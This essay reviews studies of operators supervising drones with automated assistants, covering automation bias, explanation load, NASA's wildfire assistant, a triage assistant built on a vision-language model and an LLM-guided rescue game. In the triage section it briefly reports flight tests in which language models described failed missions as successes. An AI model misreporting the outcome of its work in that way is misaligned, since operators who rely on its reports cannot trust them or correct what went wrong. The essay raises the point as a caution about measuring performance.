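People also believed drones that were wrong. In one video, a drone mistook an object for a person and began to follow it. Workers answered 23% of questions about that mission correctly, compared with 62.5% for a video in which a drone correctly detected mist. Five of the seven experienced participants also believed there was a person. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang conclude that explanations made automation bias worse. Their study can't show this, because everyone saw explanations of some kind. The videos also showed different events, and a small figure on the ground may be harder to judge than mist.

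They recommend leaving out flight details, limiting an explanation to about four pieces of information, and prioritising decisions that could endanger the mission. They also suggest adjusting the detail to the drone's confidence, as their own design did by showing the box only when confidence was low. That reduces clutter, but it gives people the least help when a drone is confident and wrong. This happened in the video with minimal explanations, where one drone reported mist that didn't exist.

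### One plan or several video feeds

Operators need different information for different jobs. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022), a review of transparency research, distinguishes between responding to a machine's proposals, supervising the machine and monitoring it. The Western Australian students were responding to proposals, while the people watching the search drones were monitoring.

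Reasons are easier to use with a single proposal partly because nothing else happens while the person reads. The students' map stayed the same until they chose. With several drones, reading about one means not watching the others. If *n* other drones each report something every *T* seconds on average, and an explanation takes *t* seconds to read, the number of new reports during that time is on average

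*n* × *t* / *T*.

If three other drones each report once a minute, an average of 0.6 new reports will arrive while an operator reads a 12-second explanation, and 0.15 during a 3-second one. The students had no other drones reporting to them, so extra detail only added to their reading time.

The Recommender's evidence was also easier to check than drone video. All the information it should have used was on the map as numbers, and its chart showed which of them it had used, so an error appeared as a missing symbol or a wrong figure. To check whether a drone has found a person, the operator has to find the right video feed and interpret a moving picture before the scene changes.

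Finally, the students had to accept or reject every proposed plan, and they learned after each mission whether they had been right. Someone monitoring several feeds can miss an explanation and seldom gets such feedback.

Reasons can still help a busy person. Tatasciore and colleagues cite earlier experiments from their laboratory that added a second task or time pressure. People still used the advice more accurately with high transparency, but this didn't offset the harm from the extra demands. No experiment here has used the same recommendations and reasons with one feed and then with several, so it isn't clear which of the differences above matters most.

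For now, it seems sensible to give an operator watching several feeds a short reason and the image it is based on, and to save the full reasoning until they have time to read it. An operator with only one plan to approve can see all of this at once.

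## Assistants that assess risk and give advice in fires and searches

Unlike the students in Western Australia, who always knew when they had a decision to make, an operator supervising drones over a fire first has to notice that something has gone wrong. In *Human-Autonomy Teaming Assistant to Support Small Uncrewed Aircraft Systems for Wildland Firefighting*, Dulchinos, Pradhan and colleagues (2024) at NASA's Ames Research Center tested an assistant that pointed out a growing problem and then recommended a response.

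### Four drones over a wildfire

Ten certified drone pilots each supervised four simulated drones that mapped a wildfire and the firebreaks that bulldozers were clearing. The pilots averaged 115 hours of drone experience, and nine had also flown crewed aircraft.

Each 15-minute mission included a problem. In the "low-complexity" event, one drone's battery began to drain abnormally fast, and the best response was to send that drone home and give the rest of its route to another. In the "high-complexity" event, a weather inversion (warm air that traps haze and smoke below it) reduced visibility for all four drones. This was simpler to handle, because one command could send them all home.

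Each pilot dealt with both events twice, once with the assistant and once without, and the order of the two conditions varied between pilots. Without it, they had to spot the problem in the battery and weather readings and pick a response from a short list of ready-made commands. With it, they had the same readings and commands, plus three kinds of help:

- **A risk score.** A number from 0 to 100 combined the risks of injury, losing a drone, running out of time and overloading the pilot. It was green below 50, yellow from 50 and red from 80.
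- **Chat messages.** The assistant reported each change in the score, and the pilot could type "why" to see the reasons.
- **A recommendation.** When the score reached 50, the assistant proposed a command and preselected it for the affected drones. The pilot could carry it out, change it or ignore it, so this was management by consent.

The researchers scripted the scores and messages in advance, so the experiment tested how pilots respond to sound advice, not how well software can assess risk.

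### Similar ratings, different actions

| Ten pilots | Without assistant | With assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Average workload (NASA-TLX) | 22.4 | 20.9 |
| Average situation awareness (SART, maximum 46) | 27.4 | 27.3 |
| Average trust (1 to 5) | 4.33 | 4.55 |
| Pilots who acted on the battery fault | 2 | 10 |
| Pilots who acted on the loss of visibility | 5 | 10 |

Dulchinos and colleagues report no significant differences in performance, workload, situation awareness or trust. Their tests support this for workload, situation awareness and trust, which were ratings. For performance, however, the paper gives only counts and average times, and the counts suggest a difference. Eight pilots acted on the battery fault only when they had the assistant, and none acted only without it. A simple paired test gives *p* = 0.008. For the loss of visibility, the corresponding counts were five and none, and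 the same test gives *p* = 0.06.

Pilots also acted faster with the assistant. When visibility dropped, they gave their first command after an average of 34 seconds with it and 67 seconds without it. The 67-second average excludes the five pilots who never responded, so the comparison understates the difference.

The researchers believe that most pilots without the assistant didn't notice the battery fault. That may explain why the ratings were so similar, since a pilot who doesn't know about a fault has no extra work to do and no reason to feel unaware. A direct question about battery levels would probably have separated the two conditions better than SART's self-ratings.

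Using the assistant did not reliably teach pilots to spot the fault themselves. If five of the ten pilots used it first, at least three of those five missed the same kind of fault later that day without it.

It is less clear which part of the assistant helped, because the experiment had no condition with an alert but no advice. A plain alert that a battery was draining too fast might have worked just as well. Nine of the ten pilots followed the recommendation in both events, and the other pilot acted before it arrived in one of them. Half of the pilots carried out the first command without previewing it. Since the advice was always sound, these figures don't show whether the pilots evaluated it or just accepted it.

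The pilots preferred having the assistant. Nine of the ten strongly agreed that it was useful, and one said the reminder "made sure I didn't miss anything". All ten said the station gave them the right amount of information when they had the assistant, but three wanted more when they didn't. With the assistant, they also agreed more strongly that the station made them aware enough to handle unplanned events (4.7 against 4.0 out of 5, *p* = 0.045), though this was the only one of four similar statements to show a significant difference. Several wanted to see the reasons for a recommendation without having to ask.

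### What ten pilots can rule out

The power of an experiment is its chance of detecting a real effect of a given size. Brysbaert (2019), in *How Many Participants Do We Have to Include in Properly Powered Experiments?*, calculated power for experiments in which everyone tries both conditions, measuring effects in standard deviations of the difference between a person's two scores. An effect of 0.4, which about two thirds of people would show, is large enough to matter in practice. An experiment with ten people would give a significant result for an effect of that size only 24% of the time, and it would need 52 people to do so 80% of the time. With ten people, the effect would have to be about one standard deviation to have an 80% chance of being detected.

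The workload ratings still make it unlikely that the assistant halved workload, but it could have cut workload by a quarter or raised it by a seventh. This range comes from a 90% confidence interval that runs from about 6 points lower with the assistant to 3 points higher. The interval assumes a correlation of 0.5 between pilots' ratings in the two conditions, because the paper doesn't report the actual figure.

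Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026) explain in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* that two conditions count as practically the same only if the whole 90% interval falls within a limit the researchers set beforehand. Here, NASA could conclude that workload stayed the same only if a 6-point change was unimportant. According to Brysbaert, ruling out differences above 0.2 standard deviations requires 215 people.

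The study had limits that more pilots would not have fixed. Workload was hardly higher in the high-complexity event than in the low-complexity one (22.1 against 21.2), and Dulchinos and colleagues suspect that the task was too easy. Trust had little room to rise from 4.33 out of 5, and the pilots may have been rating the whole control station. Adding air traffic could make the task harder. In the wildfire simulation in Oregon State University's *Drones for disaster response*, pilots had difficulty with other aircraft, especially when two appeared at once from distant places.

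### Advice calculated during the mission

*Advising Agent for Supporting Human-Multi-Drone Team Collaboration* describes a program, built at Bar-Ilan University, that advises one person supervising six simulated search drones. The researchers recorded people doing the mission, then simulated about 1,000 variations in which the operator made slightly different choices. They used these to train a model to predict how well a mission would go after each possible action. During a search, the program compares the available actions at regular intervals and whenever a drone sends an alert. It then shows up to three suggestions, which the operator can ignore.

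The paper reports significantly better performance with the program than without it. The researchers also took eight people's missions and simulated changing the drones' detection thresholds halfway through. Raising the thresholds, which means fewer alerts, led to the most targets being found in five missions. Leaving them alone was best in the other three, and lowering them was never best. The operators in these runs were simulated too, but the result fits the idea that when one person has to check every alert, extra alerts can cause that person to miss more targets than the alerts reveal.

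The program also prioritizes malfunctioning drones, because operators who left them waiting tended to find fewer targets. This is weaker evidence, since an operator who was already struggling would probably both leave drones waiting and miss targets.

Scheduling may be an easier job for an assistant. *Lessons Learned* (Braun, 2025) describes a later NASA study in which 11 people each used six drones to deliver supplies after a hurricane. They had to book every flight with a traffic-management system that kept drones at least a minute apart, and they found it hard to choose times it would accept. A typical participant completed 83% of the tasks, but one completed only 55%. Braun suggests that software could propose launch times. It could calculate a free slot, and the traffic system would check it before take-off.

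### Lower workload in a triage simulation

Saha, Jagadeesha and colleagues (2026), in *A Systems Engineering Framework for Vision-Language-Enabled UAV Triage and Disaster Response*, tested an assistant that interpreted the state of a drone mission and offered guidance. It used a vision-language model, which can interpret both pictures and text. In a task lasting about five minutes, seven people monitored one simulated drone on a mission to help triage casualties, or decide who needs care first. They tracked the drone's status and responded to prompts, with and without the assistant.

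| Average for seven people (1 to 5) | Without assistant | With assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 2.29 | 1.43 |
| Effort | 2.43 | 1.43 |
| Frustration | 2.86 | 1.86 |
| Trust in the assistant | – | 4.64 |
| Clarity of its communication | – | 4.50 |

Each workload rating fell by about one point. Saha and colleagues report the figures without significance tests and advise caution. They also don't give the order of the two conditions, so practice could explain some of the drop if everyone started without the assistant.

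More importantly, the study didn't measure performance. People will find a mission less demanding if they read a summary instead of the drone's data, whether or not the summary is right. In flight tests by Ramos Silva and Burke, language models sometimes reported failed missions as successes, and an operator who believed such a report would also have felt less busy.

The trust score is the average rating of two statements, that the assistant's support felt reliable and that its behaviour was predictable. Seven people rated both, so 4.64 means 65 points out of a possible 70. They gave these ratings only for the condition with the assistant, so there is no baseline for comparison. NASA's pilots gave their control station 4.33 on a different five-point questionnaire when it had no assistant. A high score after a few minutes may reflect how people answer such questions more than it reflects the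 assistant.

The task was also simpler than real triage. Saha and colleagues left multiple victims, low batteries and communication delays for future studies. They designed a component to check the model's plans against safety limits and airspace rules, but had not yet built it.

### Guidance at the press of a key

Oveisi and Manjunatha (2026), in *LLM-Mediated Human-AI Interaction in Search and Rescue*, measured performance, but their task involved no aircraft. Thirteen people moved through the rooms of a computer game, looking for keys, avoiding fire and rescuing victims whose health was declining. They could see only the nearby part of the map. A trial ended after 15 minutes or 1,000 moves.

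Each player did one trial without help and two with a language model. When they had the model, pressing a key brought up written directions and showed the victims' health for five seconds. Ordinary code had already worked out which victims the player could reach, how far away they were and whether they would survive until the player arrived. The model's instructions included rules for choosing among them, so much of its job was to put the answer into words.

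With guidance, people scored significantly more points and rescued significantly more victims per move, but not significantly more victims in total. For the rate to rise while the total stayed about the same, they must have made fewer moves, perhaps because reading the messages took time. The effect on the total is uncertain. If the researchers used natural logarithms, the published estimate is compatible with anything from about 30% fewer victims to 55% more.

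The extra points probably came from avoiding mistakes. Players earned 10 points for a rescue but lost 20 for picking up a dead victim and 10 for picking up a decoy. Players without guidance never saw anyone's health, so the five-second health display could have produced much of the improvement without any advice from the language model. A trial with the health display but no written directions would test this.

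### Where experts and novices looked

Oveisi and Manjunatha divided the players into "experts" and "novices" by their scores on two attention tests, in which they tracked moving objects and searched for a shape. "Expert" therefore refers to good visual attention, not rescue experience.

An eye-tracker recorded where novices and experts looked. The published estimates imply that guidance reduced the share of time novices spent looking at the game by about 18 percentage points, compared with about 7 for experts. Experts also made more fixations and eye movements with guidance, while novices showed no significant increase. Oveisi and Manjunatha conclude that experts kept checking the advice against the scene while novices relied on it more passively.

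The difference in time spent looking at the game is significant, but that explanation of it is less certain. Players had to look at the game to move, whether or not they were checking the advice. The eye-movement figures are totals for each trial, so longer trials would raise them. If novices depended more on the chat window, one would expect their extra time on it to be greater than experts', but the difference was not significant. Experts also didn't gain significantly more from the guidance than novices did. The study included no deliberately wrong advice, which would have been the best test of who was checking.

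Studies outside aviation give better evidence that experience changes how people use advice. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), experienced tutors and novices made teaching decisions with an AI's suggestions. Novices followed the AI more often and were more accurate overall, but they accepted more of its mistakes. Experienced tutors sometimes rejected good suggestions. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) found a similar tendency in expert players in a question-answering contest, who failed to benefit from good AI answers in 3.9% of cases and were misled by bad ones in 1.7%.

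Which habit works better depends on the quality of the advice. Let *a* be the share of advice that is right, *r* the share of right advice a person accepts, and *w* the share of wrong advice they correct. Then

accuracy = *a* × *r* + (1 − *a*) × *w*.

As an invented example, suppose a novice accepts 97% of right advice and corrects 20% of wrong advice, while an expert accepts 88% and corrects 60%. If 90% of the advice is right, the novice is right 89% of the time and the expert 85%. If only 70% is right, the novice drops to 74% and the expert to 80%. They are equally accurate when about 82% of the advice is right. This calculation treats all mistakes as equally bad, so it would undervalue the expert where accepting a wrong answer could kill someone.

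Checking also takes time. Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, followed 20 professionals and found that experts more often steered the AI and reviewed its work critically, while novices more often delegated and checked the work only superficially. People who worked in ways that preserved their understanding tended to leave more of the task unfinished. An operator with four drones in the air may not have time to be as careful as experts usually are.

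*The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) defines expertise as how competent people believe they are, and predicts that those who rate themselves highly will discount even good advice. A drone crew's confidence in its own skill, its flying hours and its scores on an attention test could each predict something different about how it uses an assistant. NASA's certified pilots showed no sign of discounting advice, but their problems were clear and they received no wrong advice.

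### Who starts the exchange

| | Who starts | When advice arrives | What the operator can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| NASA wildfire | The assistant | When the risk score reaches 50 | Battery and weather readings, the reasons, and a preview of the command |
| Triage simulation | Apparently the assistant | During the mission, as prompts | The drone's status and mission updates |
| Search game | The player | After a key press | The nearby map, and victims' health for five seconds |

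An assistant that speaks only when asked doesn't interrupt anyone, and it works well when the person already has a question, such as which victim to reach first. It would have done little for the eight NASA pilots who missed the battery fault, because they didn't know there was anything to ask about. The assistant has to raise faults like that itself. It can still leave further explanation until the pilot asks "why", as NASA's did, although several of its users would have liked the reasons straight away.

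Operators can check advice only against information they have. A NASA pilot could compare a warning about a battery with the battery reading on the timeline. A player in the search game could see whether there was a door to the north, but once the five seconds were up, had no direct way to check whether the victim behind it was still alive. Players could have checked this if the health reading had stayed on the screen for as long as the advice applied.
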